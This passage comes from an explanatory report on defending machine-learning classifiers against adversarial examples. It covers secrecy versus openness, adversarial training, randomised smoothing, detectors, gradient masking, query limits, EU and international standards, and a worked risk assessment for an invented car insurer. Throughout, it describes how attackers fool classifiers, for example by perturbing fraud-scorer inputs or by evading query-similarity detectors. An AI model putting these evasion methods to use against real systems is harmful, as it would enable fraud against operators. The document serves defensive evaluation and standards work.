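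In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carlini, Athalye and colleagues apply the principle to machine learning. They recommend assuming that the attacker knows exactly how a defence works, and they accept a small secret only if the operator can easily replace it after a leak and an attacker cannot extract it by sending queries. Adding the same secret random numbers to every output of a network fails the second condition, because an attacker who knows what the output should be can subtract it to find the numbers. Random numbers that the application draws afresh for each input meet both conditions.

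A trained model has no obvious part that works like a cipher key:

| Secret | Can the operator replace it after a leak? | Can queries reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Cipher key | Yes, quickly | No, if the cipher is sound |
| Parameters | Only by retraining, and the new model may have similar weaknesses | Exactly for a small linear model, approximately for many others |
| Training data | No, old records remain informative | Sometimes, in part |
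| Features and preprocessing code | Only by redesigning part of the application | In part |
| Secret key used in preprocessing | Yes, but the model needs retraining | Perhaps not, but an attacker with enough queries may not need it |

Stolen parameters remain useful after the model is retrained, because the old model is a good substitute for the new one. In the earlier experiment by Mądry and colleagues, an attack computed on an independently trained copy did about 60% as much damage as one computed on the target. If that result is typical, retraining would remove less than half of what the thief gained.

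Several researchers have tried to defend models with a secret key. *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (2018) proposes a secret transformation and assumes that the attacker knows everything else about the architecture, has the training data and sees the outputs. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) uses a secret key to transform each image before it enters the network. *The Taboo Trap* (2018) describes a detector that monitors certain values inside the network, and the choice of values acts as the key. A vendor could use different keys for its cheap consumer products and its expensive industrial ones, so that attacks developed on the consumer products would fail on the industrial ones.

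Gmail's byte scrambling uses the same idea and is the best evidence for it. But these defences protect only against attackers who lack the key, and changing a scrambled model's key requires retraining the model.

### What secrecy can still achieve

The argument against secrecy is that it doesn't remove adversarial examples, so an attacker can still find them another way, for example with a substitute model. The attacks on commercial image models support this, since researchers computed them using only public models. Zhang and colleagues add that real attackers could test several altered pictures on a private account and publish only one that works, so the measured success rates understate the risk.

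Secrecy still makes many attacks harder. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) favours openness but acknowledges that hiding the design of a well-protected system can help, because attackers first have to work out how it operates. The paper objects to relying on secrecy as the main protection, because doing so creates false confidence and excludes people who might have found and reported flaws.

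*Gaming security by obscurity* (2011) disputes Kerckhoffs's principle. It argues that requiring a system to withstand unlimited probing makes security look like a game that favours the attacker.

The experiments support the weaker claim that secrecy makes attacks harder. Most of the stickers failed against commercial cars, and Gmail's secret key cut a well-equipped attacker's success rate to 20%. *Old Tricks, New Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which attacks transferred much less reliably when the attacker's data source, architecture or balance of classes differed from the target's. It also notes that simple image changes can still work without any optimisation, so poor transfer does not rule out every attack.

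A delay is useful if the operator acts during it. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*, recommend simulating attacks and strengthening the classifier before release. They treat secrecy as an addition to this work and want operators to justify relying on any secret. An operator should therefore test the application with all its secrets exposed, to measure how much protection would remain after a leak.

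### Adversarial training

Adversarial training teaches a model to give the right answer on manipulated inputs. Mądry and colleagues write it as a minimum over a maximum:

min_θ E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max_{δ ∈ S} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner part is the attack. For an input x with correct label y, it searches for the change δ that maximises the loss L, where S is the set of changes that the perturbation budget allows. The outer part is the training, which searches for the parameters θ that minimise E, the average of this worst-case loss over the data.

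Nobody can solve the inner part exactly for a large neural network, so developers approximate it:

1. Take a batch of training examples.
2. Run PGD against the current model to find a damaging change to each one.
3. Adjust the parameters to reduce the loss on the altered examples, which keep their correct labels.
4. Repeat with the next batch, attacking the updated model.

The inner part is easy for the insurer's linear fraud scorer because, with a budget of 0.1, the worst change always lowers the log-odds by 0.1 × (2 + 1 + 3 + 2) = 0.8. A fraudulent claim stays flagged under every allowed change only if its log-odds start at 0.8 or higher. Adversarial training adjusts the weights and the bias to bring more fraudulent claims above this margin. If fraudulent and honest claims overlap, the scorer may also flag more honest customers.

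If a model's worst-case loss were close to zero, no allowed change would fool it, however much the attacker knew. Real models are far from this, and PGD may miss the worst change. Adversarial training therefore gives good experimental evidence of robustness but no proof. Mądry and colleagues found that it needs larger networks than ordinary training, because the boundary between the classes must be more complicated.

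The method requires a lot of computation. A typical ten-step attack makes each training step take nine times as much computation, according to Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. Training their best model took 300 million synthetic pictures and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations, just to classify the small photographs in CIFAR-10.

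RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks such models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared its entries with ordinary models. The leading entries were:

| Images | Largest change per colour value | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy | Best ordinary model, unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% |
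| ImageNet | 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.0% |

These figures were current in July 2026, but the newest entry dated from 2024. All three models use *MeanSparse* (2024), a method that modifies a network after adversarial training. In the paper's own tests with 50 steps of PGD, the method raised the robust accuracy of a CIFAR-10 model from 76.36% to 78.21% and hardly changed accuracy on unaltered images.

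A robust accuracy of 75.28% is a large improvement on an ordinary network, which usually classifies almost nothing correctly under the same attack. It is still poor protection against an attacker who can choose which images to submit. If the attacker submits five images and the results are independent, the chance that at least one is misclassified is 1 − 0.7528⁵, or about 76%.

The loss of accuracy on unaltered images matters too. On CIFAR-10, the robust model gets 6.4% of these images wrong, almost 13 times the 0.5% error rate of the best ordinary model. Part of the difference comes from the choice of network. Where Bunzel could compare models with identical architectures, robust training lowered this accuracy by an average of 4 to 14 percentage points, depending on the test.

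More computing power alone will probably not solve the problem. Bartoldson and colleagues predicted that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 would level off near 90%, and that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations with the methods of the time. That many operations would take 25,000 of the graphics processors they considered about 3,000 years. In their small test, people also scored only about 90%, because some attacks had changed the pictures so much that the original label no longer fitted. Better training methods could make the estimate of operations obsolete, but they would not correct those labels.

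### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives a mathematical guarantee for an individual input. The application makes many copies of the input, adds fresh random noise to each one, and returns the label that the model gives most often. If the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the leading label has a probability p of more than one half, no change with a Euclidean length below

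R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the answer. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, for example 0.95 into about 1.65. The proof holds even if the attacker knows the parameters, the code and the amount of noise.

If the insurer adds noise with σ = 0.1 to the fraudulent claim, the scorer flags about 95% of the noisy copies, which gives R = 0.1 × 1.65 = 0.165. This equals the smallest successful change calculated earlier from the weights, so smoothing has not made the linear scorer harder to fool. A fraudster who changes the claim by slightly more than 0.165 still gets it approved. The formula is more useful for neural networks, where the distance to the nearest mistake is hard to calculate and training on noisy inputs can increase it.

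The guarantee covers changes of small Euclidean length, which can mean a tiny change to each colour value when spread over a large picture. In 2019 Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter used smoothing to guarantee correct answers for 49% of ImageNet test photographs against changes of length less than 0.5. If an attacker spreads such a change evenly over a 299 by 299 colour photograph, each colour value moves by about 0.001, or a quarter of one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The attacks on commercial image models used changes of 8 or 16 steps.

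Smoothing does not make the original answer correct. If the model already mistakes a forged invoice for a real one, the guarantee applies to that wrong answer too. The guarantee also does not cover a large sticker, a rotated photograph or new objects in a PDF, unless there is a separate proof for that kind of change.

The application has to estimate p from a limited number of noisy copies, so the calculated guarantee has a small chance of being wrong, which the operator sets. A reliable estimate can take thousands of runs of the model per input. That may be practical for an insurance claim, but it is usually too slow for a car.

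### Detecting manipulated inputs

A detector tries to recognise an adversarial example and reject it instead of classifying it. It may look for unusual statistics in the input, compare the model's outputs before and after slightly blurring the input, or monitor values inside the network, as in *The Taboo Trap*. A person can review rejected inputs, which makes detection attractive for applications that don't need an immediate answer.

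Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose an insurer receives 10,000 claims a day, ten of which are manipulated. A detector that catches 90% of manipulated claims and wrongly rejects 1% of the others will find nine of the ten. It will also reject about 100 ordinary claims, so only about 8% of its alarms will be genuine.

The attacker can also compute an input that fools both the detector and the model it protects. In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner defeated ten published detectors, most of them with attacks designed for the specific detector. Detection can still make such attacks harder, as the detector in *Backdoor as Probe* did.

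### Why hidden gradients failed

Some defences stopped attacks only by making the gradient useless, which researchers call gradient masking. If the insurer's code rounds every input to one decimal place before scoring it, a tiny change to the amount has no effect, so the calculated gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. Rounding makes the adversarial example harder to find but does not remove it. The altered claim from the earlier example, with every input moved by 0.1, still scores 0.475 and passes.

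*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had just accepted. All nine were supposed to withstand an attacker with full knowledge, but seven depended on masked gradients. Staying within the perturbation limits set in the defences' own papers, the researchers broke one of these seven partly and the other six completely, reducing their accuracy under attack to between 0% and 9%. The defence by Mądry and colleagues, one of the two that did not mask gradients, kept an accuracy of 47%.

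The seven defences masked their gradients in three ways:

- Some used steps without a useful gradient, such as rounding. The attackers approximated the gradient, as with JPEG compression.
- Others changed the input or the network at random. The attackers averaged over many random draws, as with physical objects.
- Others ran a long cleaning process on each input, through which the gradient became vanishingly small or extremely large. The attackers searched only among inputs that the cleaning process would leave unchanged, so they no longer needed a gradient through it.

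Any of five test results suggests that a defence has only masked its gradients: one-step attacks do better than attacks with many steps, attacks without the parameters do better than attacks with them, random guessing finds adversarial examples that PGD misses, a larger budget does not raise the success rate, or an unlimited budget does not bring it to 100%. But Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warn that a defence can mask gradients without showing these signs.

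Carlini and colleagues write that a defence that resists a fully informed attacker will also resist a less informed one. Mahmood and colleagues reply that this is not always true in machine learning, and recommend testing against both. Carlini and colleagues are right about attackers, because an attacker who has the model's parameters can always ignore them and use a black-box method. But a tester who tries only gradient attacks may miss a weakness that simple queries would expose, so Mahmood and colleagues are right to recommend both tests.

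### Recent results from adaptive attacks

A convincing test of a defence therefore needs adaptive attacks. Carlini and colleagues see very little value in testing a defence against attackers who are unaware of it. Random tests cannot replace adaptive attacks. If a model fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests have only about a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, whereas an attacker deliberately searches for such inputs.

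Adaptive attacks and standard tests both take work to get right. *RobustBench* (2020) excludes defences with zero gradients, random behaviour or an optimisation loop during use, because these features often make gradient attacks harder without making the model much more robust. The leaderboard's maintainers also invite outside researchers to submit adaptive attacks, since developers may design new defences to do well on AutoAttack.

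*Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) examines defences that add dummy classes to a model's outputs. A standard attack may stop once it pushes an input into a dummy class, although this does the defender no harm. The test then overestimates how robust the defence is, because the search ends before it finds a change that would do real damage. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) reports that adaptive attacks can bypass leading defences that distort the returned scores but leave the label unchanged.

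Even a careful evaluation can miss a weakness if it tests changes separately but not together. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) re-examined a defence against the reconstruction of training data. The defence's developers had tested it with a different loss function and with a higher learning rate, but not with both together, and so had missed a serious weakness. Reconstruction attacks and adversarial examples have different aims, but testers of any defence can make the same mistake.

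Adaptive attacks also badly weakened several defences described earlier, such as JPEG compression, though some defences kept part of their effect. An operator should therefore distrust a defence's high robust accuracy if nobody has tried to design an attack against that particular defence.

### Query limits and coarser answers

An operator can also restrict how much an attacker learns from the running application. If an attack needs Q queries, and each of k accounts may send m queries a day, it takes

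Q / (k · m) days

An attack with 2,000 queries takes one account 40 days at 50 queries a day, but 40 accounts can finish it in one day. The same limit affects the attacks from earlier sections very differently:

| Attack | Queries | Time with one account | Accounts needed to finish in one day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the insurer's scorer from its decisions | About 40 | 1 day | 1 |
| RayS | 328 | 7 days | 7 |
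| Example with 2,000 queries | 2,000 | 40 days | 40 |
| HopSkipJump | 3,591 | 72 days | 72 |
| Ilyas and colleagues, top label only | 2.7 million | 148 years | 54,000 |

The price of an account often matters more than the daily limit. If an attacker can open an account with a €5 phone number, 40 accounts cost €200. If each account requires an insurance policy at €500 a year, 40 accounts cost €20,000 a year, and each one needs a plausible identity.

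Closing suspicious accounts makes the attack even harder. Suppose half of the 2,000 queries receive the label "fraud" and the insurer closes each account after its third "fraud" label. The attacker then needs at least 334 accounts. Attacks designed to avoid flagged queries would need fewer, and the rule may also close honest customers' accounts.

Giving less precise answers protects a simple model less than it seems to. If the insurer rounds its scores to whole percentages, the five queries from the earlier example return 27%, 73%, 12%, 88% and 5%. From these, the attacker calculates weights of 1.99, −1.00, 2.99 and −1.95, almost the same as the real weights of 2, −1, 3 and −2. If the insurer hides the score completely, the attacker needs about 40 queries instead of five.

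The effect of hiding scores can be much larger for images, although RayS shows that some attacks still need few queries without them. Hiding scores also deprives honest customers of useful information.

Most query attacks send a long series of almost identical inputs, so the operator can look for those too. The application stores a short fingerprint of each input and raises an alarm when too many new inputs resemble earlier ones. If it compares inputs from all accounts, spreading the attack over 40 accounts no longer hides it.

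Attackers can evade this defence by rotating, cropping or recolouring each picture so that the fingerprints differ, or by taking larger steps between queries. In 2023 Ryan Feng and colleagues first sent test queries to learn how similar queries had to be for a detector to flag them, then adjusted their attacks to stay below that level. On several datasets, this raised the success rate from almost zero to almost 100%. A strict detector may also flag honest users, such as someone who uploads ten photographs of the same damaged car.

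None of these limits stops an attacker who computes the adversarial example on a substitute model and submits it once, or who can run the target model on their own phone.

### Measures outside the model

An operator that cannot make a model robust can still reduce the harm from its wrong answers. A second sensor helps if the same manipulation does not affect it. Tencent's researchers switched on a Tesla's wipers by showing its camera a computed image, but a separate sensor that measured water on the windscreen would have detected none.

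If an attack fools the camera 90% of the time and the second sensor 10% of the time, and the two fail independently, it fools both 9% of the time. Two cameras with similar models give much less protection, because the attack may transfer from one to the other. The operator also has to decide what the car does when the sensors disagree, because if it brakes every time, an attacker can stop the car by fooling one sensor.

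Human review is useful for expensive or irreversible decisions. Many adversarial examples keep their original meaning for people, so a moderator can still recognise an explicit picture that has been altered to fool the model. The reviewer needs the original file, since someone who sees only the model's score or summary may repeat its mistake. Forged invoices are harder for reviewers to catch because they are meant to deceive people too.

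Reviewers can handle only a limited number of cases. If the insurer sends every claim above €2,000 to a reviewer, fraudsters will submit claims of €1,900. The rule still limits how much they can gain from each claim.

The application can also limit what a single decision can trigger. Suppose the insurer automatically pays at most €500 per claim and at most two claims per customer a year. A customer who fools the model can then gain at most €1,000 a year, however well they understand it. Someone with fifty false identities could still gain €50,000, so the insurer also needs a limit on total automatic payments and an alarm for unusual increases in them.

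Random audits make repeated fraud risky. If the insurer manually checks 5% of approved claims, someone with 20 approved fraudulent claims has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of having at least one checked. The insurer can publish the 5% rule without weakening it, because nobody can predict which claims it will pick. The selection is a fresh random secret, which Kerckhoffs's principle allows.

### Openness, gaming and access for auditors

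Publishing code and data lets outsiders find mistakes as well as exploit them. Hall and colleagues describe how computer security came to depend on this scrutiny. Researchers usually report a flaw to the developer and publish it only after the developer has had time to fix it. This works less well if a fix requires months of retraining. Hall and colleagues also cite the security expert Bruce Schneier's warning that open code improves security only if people actually study it and developers fix the flaws quickly.

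People affected by a decision have their own reasons to want openness. A customer whose claim the insurer rejects may want to know whether the model made a mistake, and a consumer group may want to test whether it treats some neighbourhoods unfairly. They cannot find this out from accuracy figures alone. Such unfairness often begins in the training data or the goal that the model optimises.

The "gaming" argument for secrecy is that people change their behaviour once they know how an application assesses them. Economists call this Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. If the insurer announces that extra documents lower the fraud score, fraudsters will attach more documents, and so will many honest customers. The number of documents is then a poor indicator of fraud. Hall and colleagues know of no good equivalent in security research, because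 publishing the design of a sound cipher does not make the cipher less useful.

This is a better argument for keeping some details secret than for total secrecy. Fraudsters can easily add documents but would struggle to fake a repair that the insurer confirms with the garage, so publishing the rule about confirmed repairs does little harm. In other applications, a published rule may encourage useful behaviour, such as fitting a smoke alarm to get cheaper home insurance. Secrecy can also favour experienced fraudsters, who learn the rules by submitting many claims, over honest customers, who may claim only once.

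Explanations for individual customers create a smaller version of the same conflict. If the insurer tells one person that a high number of past claims raised the score, it reveals the sign of one weight. Four such explanations could reveal all four signs, which are enough to compute the FGSM attack from the earlier example. But a fraudster could also learn the signs with a few dozen queries, so withholding explanations would protect this scorer very little. Detailed explanations could reveal much more about a complex model that users can query only a few times.

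Companies also object that openness would expose trade secrets and discourage investment. Hall and colleagues reply that the security industry heard the same objection and that more openness does not appear to have crippled the industry. Privacy is a stronger reason not to publish training data. Researchers have identified people in supposedly anonymous census records and film-viewing histories, so removing the names from old insurance claims would not be enough to protect the claimants. Synthetic data can also reveal private information.

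Giving full access only to auditors avoids part of this conflict. An auditor could examine the insurer's code, data and parameters on a computer inside the insurer's network, with no way to copy the files out. The auditor could use the parameters to run PGD and adaptive attacks, and the data to look for unfair treatment, both of which are difficult without this access.

This arrangement has weaknesses too. The public has to trust an auditor whose work it cannot repeat, and an auditor who depends on the insurer for future contracts may hesitate to criticise the insurer. Rotating auditors and letting several teams examine the same application would reduce both problems, but each additional person with access increases the risk of a leak.

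The auditor can still publish the results without revealing the secrets. A useful report would state the robust accuracy, the perturbation budget, the adaptive attacks tried and the kinds of manipulation left untested. It would show customers how easily someone could fool the application, but give a fraudster little help in working out which way to change a claim.

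## What laws, standards and assessment guides count as adequate protection

An auditor who has measured how easily an attacker can fool an application still has to decide whether the protection is good enough. Most laws and standards call for protection that is "appropriate" or "proportionate" to the risk, and they rarely set a numerical threshold. The operator has to work out what those terms mean for the application and justify the answer.

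Whether protection is adequate depends on how much damage an attack could do, how likely it is, what protection the state of the art offers and what that protection costs. A program that sorts holiday photos needs very little protection. A forgery detector that releases payments needs more, but its operator doesn't have to spend €1 million to prevent losses of €50,000. In German legal usage, "state of the art" means a level between what most practitioners already do and the newest research. On that reading, an operator would have to encrypt its model file, but not necessarily adopt a training method that has worked only on small test photographs.

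### The Fraunhofer catalogue

*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023) gives developers and assessors a procedure for judging whether protection is adequate. The guideline comes from the Fraunhofer institute IAIS and first appeared in German in 2021. It is voluntary and predates the final EU AI Act.

Poretschkin and colleagues discuss confidentiality under a risk area called "integrity and availability". Integrity means that nobody makes unauthorised or unintended changes. They count a deliberate adversarial example as a breach of integrity, because the attacker may force a particular output. They argue that attacks usually succeed more often when the attacker knows the model more precisely, so keeping the weights and training data confidential indirectly protects the application's decisions. The experiments described earlier support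 this for the parameters. For training data, it holds mainly when the attacker doesn't have the parameters and can't make many queries, a distinction Poretschkin and colleagues don't draw.

The operator first has to put a figure on the risk it will accept. It lists what could go wrong, including how useful any leaked information would be to an attacker, and estimates the damage and the probability. The expected damage per year is

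Σ nᵢ · Dᵢ

where nᵢ is the expected number of incidents of type i per year and Dᵢ is the average damage from one of them. The estimate has to allow for automated attacks, since someone with a working script can use it again and again. The operator also considers the worst case, sets a limit for each criterion and explains why these limits suit the application.

The operator also records who may see or change any data whose exposure or alteration could make the application worse, and how often, why and under what conditions they may do so. For example, a developer might need to read the weights once per release, for testing, on a company computer, while customer support would never need them.

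The operator must also limit the number of queries or explain why no limit is necessary. It must base any limit on how many queries an attacker would need to reconstruct sensitive information or to spoil the training data. This requirement leaves out the number needed to find an adversarial example, which can be much smaller. If copying a model takes 5,000 queries, a limit of 1,000 would look safe, but the RayS attack described earlier needed a median of only 328 queries.

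The technical measures are mostly familiar from general IT security:

- **Checksums or signatures** protect the training data, the trained model and other stored or incoming data against changes.
- **Encryption** or similar measures keep the same items confidential, in both the training and the production environment.
- **Access rights** follow the principle of least privilege, and every user has a unique identity.
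- **Logs** record changes to user rights, new data, each training run and, where privacy rules allow, queries and answers. They also record when someone switches the logging on or off, which an intruder might do first.
- **A plan for breaches** sets out how the operator will limit further damage, for instance by examining the application, shutting it down or switching it to a safe state.

Almost all of these requirements concern documents and processes. The only test in this risk area checks whether the application can handle a flood of requests. An assessor who used this risk area alone would learn that the insurer encrypts its model, but not how often an attack succeeds. Poretschkin and colleagues cover the model's own weaknesses separately, under reliability, so an assessment of adversarial examples needs both parts.

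Source code is another gap. The confidentiality measure lists the training data, the trained model, including its weights and hyperparameters (the settings chosen before training), and "other stored data". An assessor could interpret that last phrase broadly to include code. But a company could read the phrase narrowly, encrypt its weights and leave the preprocessing code, threshold and exceptions in a repository that every employee can open.

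ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security, closes this gap. Under its control 8.4, companies manage who can read and change source code, development tools and software libraries. The Fraunhofer catalogue already calls for operators to run a management system based on this standard. However, a company can be certified without control 8.4 if it justifies leaving it out. An assessor should therefore ask for the company's statement of applicability, which lists the controls it uses and why.

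### Retraining after the parameters leak

Poretschkin and colleagues suggest that, if the weights leak, the operator can reduce the risk of a white-box attack by retraining the model or rolling back to a previous version. The benefit is limited because, as explained earlier, the stolen model is still a useful substitute for the retrained one.

How limited the protection is depends on the application. In the earlier transfer experiments, attacks computed on a separate model lost little of their effect on medical image classifiers, but much more on Google's file-type detector when the attacker had only one substitute model. None of these studies examined a real leak. An operator that retrains by continuing from the old weights, which takes less computation than starting again, will probably end up with a model even closer to the stolen one.

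The thief may also have copied the older versions, since companies often store them together, and rolling back may lose recent improvements. Rolling back is better advice when someone has tampered with the weights, because the operator then needs a version from before the change.

The operator can check whether retraining has worked by generating adversarial examples on the leaked model and trying them on the new one. If many still succeed, the operator needs to change something the thief cannot read from the stolen file, such as a secret key in the preprocessing, or send more decisions to human reviewers.

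### What EU law requires

Article 15 of the EU AI Act explicitly covers adversarial examples. It requires providers of high-risk AI systems to make them resilient to outsiders' attempts to alter their use, outputs or performance. High-risk systems are those used for certain sensitive purposes or as safety components of regulated products. The requirement includes, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control data poisoning, adversarial examples and confidentiality attacks. The article sets no minimum robust accuracy and does not mention source code.

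These rules do not apply yet. The EU amended the Act in 2026 through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. The regulation moved the start date for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The rules for AI inside regulated products now apply from 2 August 2028.

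Missing standards were one reason for the delay. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, explains that the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The standards matter because authorities presume that a system meets the corresponding requirements if it conforms to a harmonised standard listed in the EU's Official Journal. By October 2026, CEN and CENELEC had published only one of the requested standards, on quality management.

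CEN-CENELEC's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026), also known as prEN 18282, will be the most important standard for adversarial examples, but it is still a draft. It is meant to support the part of Article 15 on cybersecurity. It has separate chapters on adversarial attacks and confidentiality attacks, and its testing chapter covers assumptions about the attacker's knowledge. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* gives 12 January 2027 as the planned publication date.

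That date may be realistic because the standards bodies have shortened the procedure. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that they can skip the final vote if the consultation result is positive. They then address any comments in the next version, so the first version could contain faults that reviewers have already pointed out.

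The draft defines an adversarial example as an input with a "small perturbation", but an attacker may add a great deal to a file, as in the attacks on PDF and malware detectors. The draft also defines "model evasion", which covers any attack that alters correct behaviour on particular inputs, whatever the size of the change. A provider that tested only small changes could claim to have dealt with adversarial examples while leaving the easier attacks untested.

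For most operators, the more immediate obligation is Article 32 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It requires anyone who processes personal data, with or without AI, to choose security measures appropriate to the risk to people, taking into account the state of the art, the cost and the nature of the processing. Its examples include encryption and regular testing. The article does not mention adversarial examples or source code, but a training set of customers' claims falls under it. The model file may too, since European data protection authorities concluded in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous.

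In December 2023, the EU's highest court ruled in a case about hacked Bulgarian tax records that a successful attack does not by itself prove that the security was inadequate. Courts have to examine the actual measures, and the organisation that held the data must prove that they were appropriate. An operator therefore benefits from recording the reasons for its security measures before a breach occurs.

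### Voluntary standards and guidance

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), or EN 304 223, is a finished European standard. It requires developers to put "proportionate protections" in place where training data or weights could be confidential. Developers who offer outsiders a programming interface must guard against attacks through it, for example by limiting how often a user can query the model. Developers must also keep training data that is not based on public sources out of production systems. The standard recommends testing by independent experts but does not require it.

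The same standard requires developers and operators to ensure that their systems withstand adversarial attacks. Nobody can meet this requirement literally for an image classifier, since even the best hardened models still make many mistakes under attack. ETSI acknowledges that some risk remains after all controls, and lets operators weigh the cost of controls according to their own tolerance for risk. Assessors will probably interpret "withstand" with these allowances in mind. EVS (2025), the Estonian standards body, lists no EU law connected to this standard, so following it does not create a presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

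ISO/IEC 27090, a newer international standard on threats to AI, came out on 14 October 2026, according to ISS's *ISO/IEC 27090:2026* (2026), a catalogue entry from the Serbian standards institute. It provides information on detecting and reducing these threats. ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*, a summary by a consultancy, describes about a page of advice on each threat, including evasion, data poisoning and model theft. The consultancy criticises the standard for largely leaving out threats from insiders, which would be a serious omission given the insider leaks described earlier.

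The taxonomy from the US agency NIST, by Vassilev and colleagues, describes attacks and the limits of known defences. It helps assessors state exactly what kind of attacker they assume, and it includes control over source code among an attacker's possible capabilities. In May 2025, US security agencies and partners in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published advice on AI data security, recommending encryption, digital signatures, records of where data came from and secure deletion. The advice mainly concerns bad or stolen data, so it does little for an operator whose customers submit altered photographs.

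In 2025, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security published test criteria for AI in finance. They turn general requirements into points an auditor can check, for instance in a credit-scoring application.

| Text | Status in December 2026 | Binding? | Data, code and adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | In force, but applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Yes, for high-risk systems | Names poisoning, confidentiality attacks and adversarial examples, but not code |
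| GDPR, Article 32 | Applies | Yes, for personal data | Security of personal data only |
| prEN 18282 | Draft, publication planned for January 2027 | No | Chapters on confidentiality attacks and adversarial attacks. Leaves conventional IT security to other standards. |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Published December 2025 | No | Proportionate protection for confidential data and weights. Systems must withstand attacks. Does not single out source code. |
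| ISO/IEC 27001 | 2022 edition | No, unless a contract requires it | Control 8.4 covers source code. No specific control for adversarial examples. |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Published October 2026 | No | Advice on evasion, poisoning and model theft |
| Fraunhofer catalogue | English version from 2023 | No | Links confidential data and weights to white-box attacks. Its confidentiality measure omits code. |
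| NIST AI 100-2 | 2025 edition | No | Describes attacks on all three, without a pass mark |
| Allied guidance on data security | Published May 2025 | No | Mainly the protection and origin of data |
| Federal Office's finance criteria | Published 2025 | No | Criteria for auditors, including security and robustness |

A contract can make a voluntary text binding. For example, a bank might require its software supplier to follow EN 304 223. A court or regulator may also use such a standard as evidence of the state of the art.

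### Assessing an insurer's photo checker

Suppose a car insurer asks customers to upload photos of damage to their cars. An AI application checks whether the photos are genuine and match the claim. If it finds nothing suspicious, the insurer pays claims of up to €3,000 without human review. The insurer and all its figures are invented, but the steps follow the Fraunhofer catalogue.

The photos show number plates, driveways and sometimes people, so the GDPR applies. The AI Act's high-risk rules probably do not apply, because they cover risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance but not car claims, and their entry on credit scoring exempts fraud detection. Since January 2025, the Digital Operational Resilience Act has also required EU insurers to manage their IT risks.

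The insurer lists its photo archive, the parameters, and the code that prepares the photos as needing protection. The code also contains the decision threshold and a list of garages whose photos skip the check. Someone who knew that list would not need an adversarial example, so the insurer considers the code as sensitive as the parameters.

The insurer decides that it can accept expected damage of €60,000 a year, and that no single incident should cost more than €250,000. It then estimates the damage from four kinds of incident, first with its present protection and then with the measures it is considering.

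| Incident | Now | Expected cost per year | With the new measures | Expected cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual fraudsters alter photos using public models | 200 attempts, 20% succeed, €1,500 each | €60,000 | 200 attempts, 20% succeed, €900 each | €36,000 |
| Parameters and code leak, and a gang uses them | 5% chance; 400 claims, 90% succeed, €1,500 each | €27,000 | 2% chance; 100 claims, 90% succeed, €900 each | €1,620 |
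| Someone replaces the model file | 1% chance, €600,000 | €6,000 | 0.2% chance, €100,000 | €200 |
| The photo archive leaks | 2% chance, €800,000 | €16,000 | 1% chance, €200,000 | €2,000 |
| **Total** | | **€109,000** | | **€39,820** |

The present protection meets neither criterion, because the expected damage is too high and three of the incidents could each cost more than €250,000. A leak of the parameters and code, for example, would cost €540,000.

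The insurer lowers the limit for automatic payment to €1,000 and adds an alarm for unusual increases in total payments, which should stop a gang after about 100 claims. Reviewers must then check another 10,000 claims a year, at €3 each. The insurer also encrypts and signs the model file, restricts access to the code under control 8.4 and deletes old photos sooner, which costs another €12,000 a year. In total, it spends €42,000 a year to reduce the expected damage by €69,180.

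The calculation also estimates the value of keeping the parameters and code secret. Better access controls cut the chance of a harmful leak from 5% to 2%. Under the old payment rules, that would save 3% of €540,000, or €16,200 a year. With the lower payment limit and the alarm in place, the gang could take only €81,000, so the same controls would save €2,430 a year. They also have other benefits, such as making it harder to replace the model file.

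The insurer tells customers only whether it has paid the claim or needs to review it. Each policy allows two claims a year with up to three sets of photos each, so an attacker gets at most six answers per policy. An attack that needs 328 queries would require 55 policies for a year. The insurer can therefore justify having no further limit on queries. It would lose this protection if it added an app feature that told customers immediately whether a photo would pass.

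About 90% of the remaining expected damage comes from fraudsters with no inside knowledge, so even perfect secrecy would hardly reduce it. The damage estimate assumes that 20% of altered photos succeed, which is a guess. The damage stays within the €60,000 limit only if the true rate is below about 31%. The insurer should therefore pay specialists to attack the whole application, including the preprocessing, with both small and large changes to the photos. They should first use public models, then the real parameters and code.

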